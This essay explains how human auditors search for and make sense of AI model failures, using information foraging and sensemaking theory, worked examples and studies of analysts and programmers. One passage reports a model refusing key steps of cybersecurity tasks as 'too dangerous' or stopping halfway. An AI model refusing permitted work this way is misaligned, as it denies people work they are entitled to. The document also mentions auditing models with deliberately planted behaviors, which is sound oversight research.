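# How human auditors form and test hypotheses about the behavior of AI models

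## Why auditing a model is a problem of limited attention

An audit of an AI model is a systematic investigation of its behavior that aims to find failures nobody has yet listed. A model is a computer program that engineers ran on many examples and kept adjusting until it did well. Nobody wrote down the rules it ended up with. The input is whatever someone gives the model, such as a typed question, a photograph or a long document. The output is what the model returns, such as a label, a paragraph of advice or, for models that can operate other software, a command to run. A failure is an output that is wrong, harmful or otherwise at odds with the model's purpose.

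Nobody wrote the rules a model follows, so auditors can't check them line by line. They learn how a model behaves largely by watching it, and a popular model produces far more output than they can read. Much of an auditor's skill therefore lies in choosing what to look at. The rest lies in turning a few odd outputs into a claim about when the model fails, and then testing that claim. Psychologists and computer scientists studied parts of this work in other settings, such as information search and intelligence analysis, long before anyone applied their ideas to auditing models.

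### Audits, auditors and benchmarks

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) defines auditing in much the same way, as probing a system systematically with diverse inputs to uncover its failures. Many kinds of auditors do this work. Large AI companies have red teams, specialists who attack a model before its release to see what breaks. Other projects recruit everyday users, whose own experience leads them to failures that specialists overlook. Some audits now use investigator agents, which are language models given tools and instructions to find out how another model behaves. Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that this government testing turned up safety problems that the developers then fixed.

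Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more narrowly, for work by outsiders with deep access to a company's non-public information, who check the company's safety claims and judge its practices as well as its models. Their definition excludes an engineer who hunts for unknown failures in an employer's own model, whose work counts as auditing in the broader sense used here. In either sense, auditors need to be free to set their own measures and criteria, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, because an auditor who only confirms the company's chosen tests will learn only about what the company chose to test.

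That freedom separates an audit from a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Because someone decided what to measure before the test ran, benchmarks are good for comparing models but poor at finding anything new. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of checklists for testing language models, saying that they give people a way to test behavior but don't help them discover behavior they had not thought of.

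Auditors also can't always tell from a benchmark score what caused it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a case in which a model scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity puzzles. Researchers read a small number of transcripts (the full records of what the model wrote and did) and found several in which it had declined to carry out key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. At least part of the low score came from unwillingness rather than a lack of skill. The researchers then searched all the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to see how common refusals were. The search caught a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase them in many ways, so finding the rest would take more work even though the researchers knew what to look for.

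Auditors have a harder task when they don't know what they are looking for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that there are so many possible inputs that auditors have to use rules of thumb to choose relevant ones, which biases the results toward whatever they happened to try. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon et al., 2022) argues that an audit run by technical experts covers only the hypotheses those experts think to test.

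Auditors also need a standard for what counts as a failure, and sometimes there isn't an agreed one. Park and colleagues list eight kinds of failure for shopping assistants, including inventing product specifications, ignoring a buyer's stated budget, and expressing unsupported certainty. An auditor can check some of these against a document, but whether others count as failures depends on who asked and what that person will do with the answer.

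### Black-box and white-box tools

A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The simplest is a chat window. Others include a program that searches stored transcripts for a phrase, and a setting that forces the model to begin its reply with words the auditor has picked, which can draw out things it would otherwise not say. A white-box tool works on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between taking in an input and producing an output. Some white-box tools translate these numbers into something a person can read, and others alter them mid-calculation so the auditor can see how the output changes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give an investigator agent tools of both kinds and compare how often it uncovers behaviors that the researchers had deliberately planted in models.

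Which tools an auditor can use depends on the access the model's owner grants. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which the auditor can send inputs and study outputs, from white-box access, in which the auditor can also inspect everything inside the model and train it further. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between. They also introduce outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation and other information about how the developer built the model and deploys it.

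*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, which yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the system's inner design, and makes queries easy to repeat. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box methods are unreliable for failures that typical tests do not trigger, which suggests that this minimum is too low. These positions are compatible, but neither solves the problem of limited attention. White-box tools give auditors even more to examine, since they can produce numbers for every word of every conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw results of such tools too long and noisy for their agent to use directly, and had to build several stages of filtering first.

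### Three hundred conversations out of 100,000

Suppose a retailer has 100,000 stored conversations from its customer-service assistant, which has a flaw that nobody at the company knows about. When a customer mentions two orders in one conversation, the assistant gives a wrong refund deadline 40% of the time. Only 1 conversation in 500 mentions two orders, so the flaw could appear in 200 conversations and does appear in 80. Leaving aside any other errors, the assistant is right 99.92% of the time, and an average score would give nobody a reason to worry.

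An auditor reads 300 conversations at random. The chance that any one of them contains the failure is 1/500 × 0.4, or 0.0008, so the chance that it does not is 0.9992. All 300 are free of the failure with probability 0.9992^300, about 0.787. The chance of meeting at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − 0.0008)^300 ≈ 0.213, or about 21%.

The chance of meeting exactly one is 300 × 0.0008 × 0.9992^299, about 18.9%. Subtracting this from the 21.3% leaves roughly 2.5% for two or more. The formula treats the draws as independent, which is very nearly true when the sample is such a small part of the whole. The table shows what an auditor would gain by reading more, assuming two minutes per conversation.

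| Conversations read at random | Reading time | No failure | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 hours | 79% | 19% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 9% | 22% | 69% |

If an auditor reads 300 conversations, by far the most likely result is that they see nothing wrong. Careful reading would not help much, because in about 55% of such samples no conversation mentions two orders. The next most likely result is a single odd case, which is seven to eight times as likely as anything resembling a pattern.

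A single odd case is hard to interpret. The conversation mentions two orders, but perhaps it is also unusually long, the customer made a spelling mistake, and one of the items was on sale. An auditor can't tell from this case alone which of these details matters, or whether any does. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, contrast this with ordinary software, where one good bug report can be enough to find and fix a fault. With a model, they write, developers often sift through thousands of errors, many of them random and never repeated, to find the systematic ones. They define a systematic failure as a group of inputs that share a meaningful feature and on which the model goes wrong significantly more often than it does overall. An auditor needs several cases to see such a pattern, and with only one might reasonably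 put it down to chance and move on.

Even the 21% is too high, since it assumes that the auditor always recognizes the failure on sight. Park and colleagues note that a harmful statement may sit in one sentence of an otherwise reasonable reply, where a reader can easily miss it. An auditor who hasn't checked the order date can't tell a wrong deadline from a right one. If the auditor catches only half of the wrong deadlines, the chance of noticing at least one drops to about 11%.

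Now suppose the auditor pulls out the 200 conversations that mention two orders and reads 20 of them. About eight will contain a wrong deadline. Forty minutes of reading reveals a failure that a hundred hours of random reading might miss, because the failure is 500 times as common in this group as in the whole collection. But to pull out that group, the auditor must already suspect that the number of orders matters.

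In practice, auditors start from cruder cues. Dubois and colleagues consider it impractical to read everything in a large collection, so they suggest sampling transcripts of different lengths, transcripts with error messages, attempts that barely passed or barely failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They also advise over-sampling categories that are rare but important. If conversations about mental-health crises make up 5% of the total, the auditor should read more of them than a random sample would include. Unlike random reading, which is slow, these rules all depend on a guess about where failures gather, and that guess can be wrong. The retailer's auditor might sensibly begin with conversations that ended in a complaint, but a customer who believes the wrong deadline has no reason to complain until much later.

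Attention can also run short within a single record. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for studying long runs by AI agents, analyzes one run in which most of the text came from subordinate agents repeatedly drafting and reviewing a manuscript. An evaluator who wanted to know how the agent arrived at its hypotheses would have to search all that text for the relevant moments. A language model could do the reading, though *Transect* warns that this gives researchers enough leeway for their choices to shape the result. The retailer could also use a language model, but one instructed to flag rude replies will miss a polite reply with the wrong date in it, so someone still has to decide what is worth flagging.

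### Four steps

Auditing has four steps: choosing where to look, organizing the findings, stating a hypothesis, and testing it. The retailer's auditor first picks some conversations to read. After finding a few wrong deadlines, the auditor sorts them, perhaps by product at first and later by number of orders. The auditor then states a behavioral hypothesis, which is a claim that the model fails more often on some describable group of inputs than it does overall. In this case, the hypothesis is that the assistant gets refund deadlines wrong more often when a customer mentions two orders. Finally, the auditor reads new conversations, some with two orders and some with one, to see whether the difference appears there too.

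Each step has its own research tradition. Information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food, deals with where to look. Research on sensemaking, or fitting observations into a structure that explains them, deals with how people organize what they find. Machine-learning researchers have worked on the third step, mostly by building methods to find and describe groups of inputs on which a model does badly. The main sources on testing are the psychology of hypothesis testing and experiments on intelligence analysts, who also must judge rival explanations from incomplete evidence.

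Researchers began to describe model auditing as sensemaking in the early 2020s. In 2021, Cabrera and colleagues used the word for how developers work through many user descriptions of a model's errors. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied the strategies ordinary users follow to search for harmful behavior, and listed sensemaking among the topics of their paper, *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues gave the fullest account. They noted that no general theory described how people make sense of what a model has learned, and proposed a framework for data scientists with four stages: surprise, schemas (the categories into which a person sorts observations), hypotheses and assessment.

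The last three stages match the steps above, but the first is less settled. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) redefines it as collecting inputs and outputs. This is closer to the auditor's actual difficulty, because auditors can't be surprised by a conversation they never open. *WeAudit* (2025), a system that helps users audit image generators, goes further and draws on models of foraging as well as sensemaking. People also don't always follow the stages in order. Rastogi and colleagues observed auditors who had received a list of topics skip open exploration and start from categories they already knew.

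The steps also differ in difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude from their experiments with investigator agents that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, while coming up with the right hypothesis among many possibilities is hard. "Easy" may be too strong for human auditors, who can misjudge evidence about their own ideas, but checking is also the easier step in the refund example, where a first check takes under an hour once the auditor thinks to count orders.

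## How auditors decide where to look

The retailer's auditor has to guess which conversations will be worth the time to read, using cues such as a topic label, a customer rating or a one-line summary. Animals face a similar problem with food. A bird in a berry bush can keep picking as the berries get scarce, or it can fly to another bush and eat nothing on the way. Biologists developed optimal foraging theory to work out which choices give an animal the most energy for the time it spends.

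In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (1995), Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card applied the same mathematics to people searching for information. They studied a browser called Scatter/Gather, which sorted a large collection into about ten clusters of similar documents and showed typical words and titles for each. Users picked the promising clusters, and the browser pooled their documents and split them into ten new clusters. Users repeated this until the list of titles was short enough to read. An auditor who browses a model's conversations by topic does much the same thing.

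Pirolli and Card's models describe what a well-adapted searcher would do, which gives a standard for judging real searchers and the tools they use. Pirolli and Card didn't claim that people have perfect information or do these calculations in their heads.

### Patches, scent and the rate of gain

An information patch is a cluster of material that is easy to search once you reach it. For an auditor, it might be a topic folder, a set of transcripts from one test, or the results of a keyword search. Information scent is the set of cues a searcher uses to guess what a patch contains before opening it. Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, notes that Scatter/Gather typically had to convey the sense of 100,000 documents in four lines of text. The retailer's collection is just as large, and its topic labels are even shorter.

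*How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes cues, which are in the environment, from scent, which exists only in the searcher's mind. On that view, two auditors can read the same label and form different ideas of what they will find behind it.

The theory's basic quantity is the rate of gain. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, gave the fullest version of the theory, and Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, restated its formulas for military intelligence analysts:

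R = G / (T_B + T_W)

R is the rate of gain, and G is the total value the searcher collects. T_B is the total time spent between patches, choosing and reaching the next one, and T_W is the total time spent within them. If an auditor measures value by the number of distinct failures found, and finds eight after one hour of choosing topics and three hours of reading, R is 8/(1 + 3), or two failures per hour.

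To predict R in advance, the searcher needs averages. Let t_B be the average time it takes to reach a patch, t_W the average time spent in one, and g the average gain from one. Let λ = 1/t_B, the number of patches the searcher reaches per minute of moving between them. In T_B minutes the searcher reaches λT_B patches, so G = λT_B·g and T_W = λT_B·t_W. Putting these into the first formula makes T_B cancel out:

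R = λg / (1 + λt_W)

Biologists know this as Holling's disc equation. Under it, a searcher can do better either by reaching patches faster or by getting more from each minute inside them. Pirolli and Card call changing the environment to do either "enrichment", as when someone saves a link or narrows a search.

### Which items are worth opening

The diet model deals with what to open and what to skip. Each type of item, i, has an average gain g_i and an average handling time t_i. Its profitability is π_i = g_i / t_i. If the searcher meets items of type i at rate λ_i, then a diet, meaning a set of types the searcher will open, yields

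R = Σλ_i·g_i / (1 + Σλ_i·t_i)

where Σ means the sum over all types in the diet. To find the best diet, rank the types by profitability and add them one at a time from the top. Stop when the next type's profitability is lower than the R of the diet so far, because opening those items would pull the average down.

Bryant repeats Pirolli's example of a woman who runs a small business by email. An order earns $10 and takes a minute to handle. One junk email in a hundred saves her $10, so reading junk is worth 10 cents a minute on average. If an order arrives every 240 minutes, handling only orders yields (10/240) / (1 + 1/240), or about 4 cents a minute, so she should read the junk too. If an order arrives every hour, handling only orders yields about 16 cents a minute, and she should ignore the junk. The amount of junk doesn't enter either calculation, so receiving more of it would not make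 it more worth reading.

Pirolli checked a rough version of this model against data from an earlier experiment, in which people used Scatter/Gather to find documents on set topics in a collection of 742,833. Experts had identified an average of 56 relevant documents for the hard topics, 303 for the medium ones and 865 for the easy ones. The model predicted that people would choose more clusters on easier topics, and they did. The predicted number of clusters was within about 25% of the actual number.

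### When to leave a topic

Once inside a patch, a searcher has to decide when to leave. The biologist Eric Charnov published the standard answer, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. The searcher should leave when the current gain per minute drops to the average gain per minute for the whole search, including travel between patches, because staying longer would bring in less than that average.

Suppose each topic in an audit contains ten distinct failures, and after t minutes the auditor has found

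g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/10))

of them. The auditor finds 6.3 in the first ten minutes and only 2.3 in the next ten, since more and more of what turns up is a repeat. At time t, new failures arrive at a rate of g′(t) = e^(−t/10) per minute. If changing topic costs t_B minutes, the overall rate is R = g(t) / (t_B + t). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

e^(t/10) − 1 − t/10 = t_B/10

which a calculator can solve by trial and error. The first two rows of the table show the answers for a slow change of topic and a quick one. In the third row, changing topic is slow again but a better display lets the auditor read twice as fast, so t/5 replaces t/10 in the exponent.

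| Situation | Best time to leave | Found, out of 10 | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing topic costs 5 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 5.8 | 25 |
| Changing topic costs 1 minute | 4.2 minutes | 3.4 | 40 |
| Changing costs 5 minutes, reading is twice as fast | 5.7 minutes | 6.8 | 38 |

The two improvements raise the rate of discovery by similar amounts but have opposite effects on coverage. Faster switching between topics increases the share of each topic's failures that the auditor leaves unfound from 42% to two-thirds, while faster reading reduces it to a third. A team that judges an audit tool by failures found per hour could therefore easily miss a drop in coverage.

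The theorem also assumes that fresh patches never run out, but an audit may have only 30 topics. With the slow change of topic, an auditor who follows the rule gets through all 30 in just under seven hours and finds 173 of the 300 failures. With the quick change, the auditor finishes in about two and a half hours and finds 102. If the auditor then marks every topic as covered, 198 failures remain. The quick change does harm only when auditors treat such short visits as thorough, since an auditor who uses the full seven hours and gives each topic about 12.6 minutes will find 215 failures.

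Sorting a list by relevance gives people a reason to stop reading it sooner. The Scatter/Gather browser listed the titles in a cluster in no particular order, so a user was as likely to find something relevant at the bottom as at the top. Pirolli and Card calculated that if the browser put the most relevant titles first, users would find relevant titles faster at the start and should then leave sooner. An audit tool that sorts transcripts by a suspicion score would give auditors the same reason to stop early, and they would not read the transcripts with failures the score doesn't pick up.

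### What the theory predicts auditors will miss

Failures with weak cues are probably the easiest to miss. Searchers choose where to look by what they expect to find, and a failure that doesn't affect a label, score or summary adds nothing to that expectation. In the diet model, a searcher ignores a type of item that ranks too low, rather than giving it less attention. For example, neither labels nor complaints point to the retailer's refund flaw, so an auditor who relies on those cues may never read the affected conversations.

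Auditors can also be expected to miss failures that take a long time to check. Suppose one in five short chats contains a failure, and each chat takes two minutes to check. One in ten long records of an AI agent's work contains a failure, but each record takes 20 minutes to check. The chats yield 0.1 failures per minute of reading and the long records yield 0.005. If finding a suitable chat takes eight minutes, reading only chats yields 0.2/(8 + 2), or 0.02 failures per minute including the search. That is still more than 0.005, so the long records aren't worth opening, however many there are. They become worth opening only when finding a chat takes more than 38 minutes.

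The third kind is harder to see. Some failures are spread thinly over many patches, so finding one doesn't help the auditor find the next. Suppose the retailer sorts its conversations into 40 topics of 2,500 each. If all 80 wrong deadlines are in one topic, they make up 3.2% of it, and an auditor who finds one and reads 100 more conversations there has a 96% chance of finding another. If the 80 are scattered at random across the topics, the chance is about 8%, and the auditor would probably find nothing more and drop the matter. If the retailer sorted the conversations by number of orders instead, the same failures would form a dense patch.

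### Players and commentators watching StarCraft

Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, gave people a task quite close to an audit. The researchers recruited 20 students with at least ten hours' experience of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight. They excluded anyone studying computer science. The students worked in pairs, and each pair examined a 16-minute recording of a match. They could pause, rewind, move around the map and open menus for more detail.

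The researchers told the pairs that one player was an AI with some flaws. Both players were actually human professionals, because the researchers couldn't find an AI that played well enough. Each pair wrote down the decisions it considered critical to the outcome, and the researchers then asked the students where they had looked and why.

Eight of the ten pairs listed the building of new bases as a critical decision at least three times each, so they clearly thought it mattered. The recording contained eight such events, and only one pair noted them all. Penney and colleagues traced nine of the misses to distracting cues, and in eight of those the pair was distracted by units that were fighting or looked about to fight. The event that pairs missed most often came late in the match, when there were hundreds of objects and events to watch. But some pairs also missed one 90 seconds in, when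 the game contained just 13 objects.

Pairs neglected scouting (sending units to see what the opponent is doing) even more, although one student had called good scouting critical. They noted scouting decisions in the first half of the match but almost stopped once the fighting began, even though the players kept scouting throughout.

These results fit the prediction about weak cues, and they show that the strength of a cue depends on what else is on the screen. Knowing what was important did not help the students much. Similarly, an auditor who believes that subtle factual errors matter most may still spend their time on rude replies.

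The study is limited evidence about audits because it was small and no AI was playing. Events in a match also pass out of view, whereas auditors can reread a stored conversation. The evidence that patience helps is mixed. The pair that noted all eight new bases took 55 minutes, against an average of 34, but another pair took 61 minutes and noted only six.

Experts get distracted too. A companion study, *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017), analyzed 16 professional commentators covering ten tournament matches between human players. Fighting influenced much of what they looked at. Signs of coming combat prompted 30 of their 51 visits to the list of each side's units, and 10 of their 13 visits to statistics on past performance came shortly after a fight had ended. Once, a pair of commentators following a battle at one player's base missed a second battle that destroyed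 a base belonging to the other player, and they had to work out afterwards what had happened.

The commentators did pay attention to scouting. They could switch the display to show only what one player could see, and 29 of the 36 times they did so, they wanted to judge what that player's scouts had found. Professionals may be better at remembering dull but important things. The display may also have helped by making this information easy to get, which counts as lower effort under the theory. The study can't separate these explanations, and commentators, unlike auditors, have to keep an audience entertained.

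### Programmers looking for bugs

Debugging, the search for the cause of a fault in a program, has drawn more foraging research. Lawrance and colleagues, whose distinction between cues and scent appeared earlier, asked professional programmers at IBM to work on two real faults, a broken feature and a missing one, in a news-reading program of about 80,000 lines. The programmers had up to an hour for each fault and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers classified the statements of ten programmers. Some were about hypotheses, explicit ideas about which code or behavior was causing the fault. Others were about scent, such as what to look for next or whether a lead was no longer worth following.

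All ten programmers talked more about scent (cues that suggested where to look) than about hypotheses, on average about four times as much. They formed few hypotheses, sometimes only one or two for a fault, and revised them far more often than they formed new ones. They eventually abandoned about half. They found much of the useful scent by luck, while looking for something else.

Lawrance and colleagues also wrote a program to predict where a programmer would go next. It compared the words in the bug report with the words around each link in the code and predicted better than similar programs that did not use scent.

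This suggests that auditors do most of their work before they have a hypothesis to test, and that they tend to modify their first hypothesis rather than drop it. But counting spoken remarks is an imperfect way to measure thought, because a programmer can hold a hypothesis for an hour without repeating it, while every new file gives them a reason to mention scent.

Other studies examined how much time programmers spend searching and what shapes the search. *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* (Piorkowski, Fleming et al., 2013) found that nine professional developers spent half their time foraging and relied on enrichment more than the researchers had expected. In a later experiment, *To fix or to learn?* (Piorkowski, Fleming et al., 2015), researchers told about half of 11 participants to fix a bug and the rest to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The two groups searched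 different kinds of patches for different kinds of information. If such a small change in instructions matters in debugging, an auditor whose job is to approve a release will probably look in different places from one whose job is to understand the model.

### How well the theory fits auditing

Pirolli's models computed scent by comparing the words on the screen with a written query, and the model of debugging used the programmers' bug report in the same way. An auditor usually has no bug report. If the auditor is looking for failures that nobody has listed, there is no text to compare with the words on the screen, so neither method can compute scent.

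Pirolli and Card partly answer this. They expected most searches to begin with a poorly defined problem, and thought information was valuable partly because it helps the searcher define that problem. The StarCraft pairs had no description of their prey beyond "critically important to the outcome", but they still followed cues in a consistent way. About half of their questions about why a player had or hadn't done something came after they saw something unexpected or failed to see something they expected. This suggests that surprise can provide scent without a known target. So can a list of tests from an AI assistant, or general signs of trouble such as error messages.

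That answer preserves the theory's concepts but not its numerical predictions. Surprise also depends on knowing what is normal, so auditors who rely on it can miss errors that look normal, such as the retailer's wrong deadlines.

Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, points out that the patch model assumes a completely informed animal, which recognizes each type of patch on sight and already knows how fast it will yield food. To apply Charnov's rule, the animal also needs to know the average rate for its whole habitat. Eliassen (2009) says it must either learn that rate or inherit some expectation of it.

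Auditors can choose where to look next by tallying the failures they find in each topic, but the tally is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in ten on some topic contains a failure, which is a very high rate. An auditor who moves on if the first ten conversations are clean will still abandon that topic about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Setting a minimum sample for every topic in advance would help, but auditors would spend more time on topics without failures.

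Pirolli and Card thought the graphs could support useful qualitative predictions without exact figures, and later researchers have used the theory this way. For example, Fleming, Scaffidi and colleagues (2013) used it in *An information foraging theory perspective on tools for debugging, refactoring, and reuse* to identify design patterns shared by successful software tools. Qualitative predictions seem the right goal for auditing too. An auditor can use the theory to predict that easier switching between topics will make auditors cover each topic less thoroughly, but not to work out that 4.2 minutes is the time to leave a real topic.

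A more practical complaint is that counting failures gives a misspelled product name the same weight as dangerous medical advice. The theory can account for severity, because G can measure any kind of value. If a failure in one of the long agent records does 50 times as much harm as a failure in a short chat, the long records yield 0.1 × 50/20, or 0.25 units per minute of reading, against 0.1 for the chats, and move to the top of the ranking. But someone has to choose the figure of 50, and Bryant raises the same problem for intelligence work, where no market price or other outside standard sets the value of a piece of information. The problem is harder for auditors, who must guess the severity of failures they haven't yet found.

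Counting distinct failures also ignores repeat sightings, and severity weights don't fix this. A second sighting is often what persuades an auditor that an odd case is part of a pattern. In the topic-switching example, suppose the auditor runs into each of the ten failures at random, on average once every ten minutes, which produces exactly the curve used above. An auditor who stays 8.6 minutes per topic will see about 2.1 of the ten failures at least twice, compared with about 0.7 for one who stays 4.2 minutes. Quicker switching lets the second auditor cover more topics and find more distinct failures per hour, but the number seen at least twice still falls from 9.4 an hour to 7.7.

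## How scattered observations become an explanation

An auditor who sees a failure twice benefits only if they notice what the two cases have in common. A model might give the wrong refund deadline to one customer who bought shoes and another who bought a kettle. If the auditor files the first case under clothing and the second under kitchenware, the two mistakes will look unrelated.

Connecting such cases is central to sensemaking. Most of what researchers know about it comes from people such as intelligence analysts, soldiers, nurses and a team of course designers at Xerox, who were not studying AI.

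### From raw sources to a report

Pirolli and Card's 2005 model of how intelligence analysts work has six stages: raw sources, a "shoebox", an evidence file, a schema, hypotheses and a presentation. For example, *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) mentions a real assignment in which an analyst had to judge whether President Estrada of the Philippines would stay in power, and found 80% of the necessary information in public sources.

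An analyst with that assignment starts from raw sources, such as newspapers, broadcasts and official reports, and puts anything that might matter into the shoebox, a loose collection of perhaps a few hundred articles. The analyst then reads these and copies the useful passages, such as a general's criticism of the president, into the evidence file. Next, the analyst arranges the passages into a schema that makes them easier to compare, perhaps a timeline or a table with a row for each political faction. The analyst uses the schema to form hypotheses, for example that the army is about to withdraw its support, and builds a case for or against each one. The last stage is the presentation, a report for the officials who will act on it. Each stage takes more effort than the one before and gives the material more structure.

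Pirolli and Card divide analysts' work into two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for, filters, reads and extracts information. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst develops a mental model and revises it until it fits the evidence. Analysts repeat each loop many times and often switch between them.

Analysts also work both upward from data to an explanation and downward from a hypothesis to more data. A pile of clippings may suggest a timeline, which in turn suggests an explanation. An analyst who then suspects that the army will desert the president may look again through the evidence file, then the shoebox, and then search for new articles about the generals. The retailer's auditor also works downward when they pull out every conversation that mentions two orders.

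Each loop has its own bottleneck. In lecture slides on Pirolli and Card's 2005 paper, *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, Rojo describes foraging as a trade-off between exploring new material, narrowing it down and reading what is left. The sensemaking loop is limited by how many hypotheses, pieces of evidence and connections a person can consider at once. Pirolli and Card suggested that a good display could hold some of these for the analyst.

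### What it costs to change categories

The loops build on earlier work at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik, Pirolli and Card, 1993) describes a team designing a general course on laser printers for Xerox technicians. The team had to find what 21 printers had in common, and each printer came with 10 to 20 documents of up to 300 pages each.

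The team's main difficulty was deciding what to record. Its first schema didn't capture differences in how the printers worked. The second did, but couldn't describe parts within parts. The third could, but it blurred the line between a subsystem and a component, so two people could reasonably describe the same printer in different ways. The fourth fixed this and was the first to produce descriptions uniform enough for a computer to group similar items reliably.

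Russell and colleagues call this cycle a learning loop. People look for a schema, fill it with data, notice what doesn't fit and change the schema. The researchers call the misfits "residue", which includes data with no place in the schema and categories that nobody uses. People use residue to decide when to add, split or merge categories. An auditor who puts a puzzling conversation in the nearest category therefore misses a sign that the categories are wrong.

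Changing a schema takes time, and Russell and colleagues break down the cost of sensemaking as follows:

C_SM = C_FR + C_IE + C_FD

C_FR is the effort needed to find a schema, C_IE the effort needed to fill it in, and C_FD the effort needed to find the data to put in it. In the printer project, a lead group spent two months on the schema, and three groups then spent five months extracting and entering data. Extraction and entry took more than 75% of the whole project. A schema flaw found in the fifth month would have taken far more work to fix than one found in the first.

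An auditor faces the same problem on a smaller scale. As the auditor reads more conversations, the evidence that the categories are wrong builds up, but so does the number of conversations to relabel. Suppose the retailer's auditor has labeled each conversation by product and now wants to label them by number of orders, which takes half a minute each. Relabeling takes 20 minutes after 40 conversations and two and a half hours after 300.

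Automation changes this calculation. Russell and colleagues compare a manual method, which produces results sooner, with a computer-based one, which produces more if the deadline is far enough away. If the auditor needs an hour to write a program that counts order numbers, relabeling by hand is quicker for fewer than 120 conversations and the program is quicker for more. But the program needs the full conversations. If the auditor kept only notes such as "wrong deadline, shoes", which omit the number of orders, someone has to go back to the originals.

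Russell and colleagues also point out that when someone supplies the schema in advance, C_FR drops to zero and people can spend the time on other steps. The drawback in an audit is that ready-made categories usually describe failures somebody has already thought of.

### How much evidence supports the model

Pirolli calls the six-stage model "notional" and describes its stages as an approximation of what several analysts did. His report describes interviews with ten military analysts, who averaged ten years' experience. The first six had mostly handled tactical questions, such as the position of a particular ship, that mattered only for a day or so. The researchers wanted to study longer, more complicated problems, so they then interviewed four analysts who had done strategic work. They asked each to reconstruct one assignment step by step and draw a timeline of it.

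Interviews like these are a sensible way to begin, but they record what people remember doing, which may be tidier than what they did. According to Rojo, Pirolli and Card presented their conclusions as preliminary and warned against generalizing from one kind of analyst to another. Designers of visual analysis software have since relied heavily on the model, but a successful tool built on its six stages doesn't prove that people think in those stages.

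The learning loop has a different weakness, which is that it is hard to imagine an observation that would have counted against it. Russell and colleagues found the loop in every case they examined, including the design of a high-school algebra course and the writing of a business newsletter. But almost any project that involves a lot of information could be described as choosing categories, filling them and changing them.

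Both accounts are more useful as checklists of where work can go wrong than as theories that predict what a particular auditor will do.

### Frames that decide what counts as data

In Pirolli and Card's model, the analyst starts with existing material and collects the relevant parts. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, by contrast, argue in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (2006) that people always begin with some viewpoint, however minimal, which they call a frame. A frame can be a story, a map, a diagram or a script. According to their data/frame theory, the frame determines what a person treats as data, and the data can in turn change the frame.

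*How Experts Sensemake*, an article on the business website Commoncog, retells several cases from a longer account that Klein and colleagues published in 2007. In one, a young sergeant on a desert exercise saw an enemy tank take cover and reported it, but most of what he could see was just terrain to him. A brigadier general with the same view knew that tanks rarely operate alone, so he checked where a second tank would probably be. He found it and kept looking until he had located a whole tank company and a camouflaged supply post.

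In another case, an army captain trying to work out why two helicopters had collided changed his frame several times, building each explanation from a few facts. He first blamed night-vision goggles, because the accident happened at night, and then the weather, because he heard it had been bad. Then he learned that one helicopter was carrying a load on a sling, which made it hard to slow down. That explained the crash but not why the least agile aircraft was at the back of the formation, so he kept looking. Eventually he found out that a change in the wind had forced the group onto an unrehearsed route, with a U-turn and a different flying order.

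According to the theory, people build a frame from at most three or four such facts, called anchors. When something doesn't fit, they can explain it away and keep the frame, compare the frame with a rival, or drop it and start again. The characteristic error is fixation, or keeping a frame after it has stopped working. The earlier people adopt a bad anchor, the harder it is for them to recover, and a fact that anchors one frame is hard to reuse in another. Experts also fixate, but they recover faster.

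These cases are weak evidence because people recounted them afterwards, knowing how things had turned out. A story about a general who searched for a second tank and found nothing would have been less likely to be retold, so the collection probably overstates how often an expert's frame is right.

### Where the two accounts predict different errors

The accounts overlap in that Pirolli and Card recognized that people misread data to fit a schema they already hold, and the misplaced helicopter is a good example of what Russell and colleagues call residue. But the accounts lead to different expectations about where most errors occur.

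In the six-stage model, material gets lost between stages. If a keyword search finds 70% of the retailer's 80 wrong deadlines, and the auditor copies half of those into the evidence file, only 28 are left to explain. A wider search or a more careful reading would keep more of them. In data/frame theory, an auditor can read all 80 conversations in full and record none of the errors, because someone who thinks the assistant's problem is rudeness will see only polite replies. More reading won't help much until that person has a different idea of what a failure looks like.

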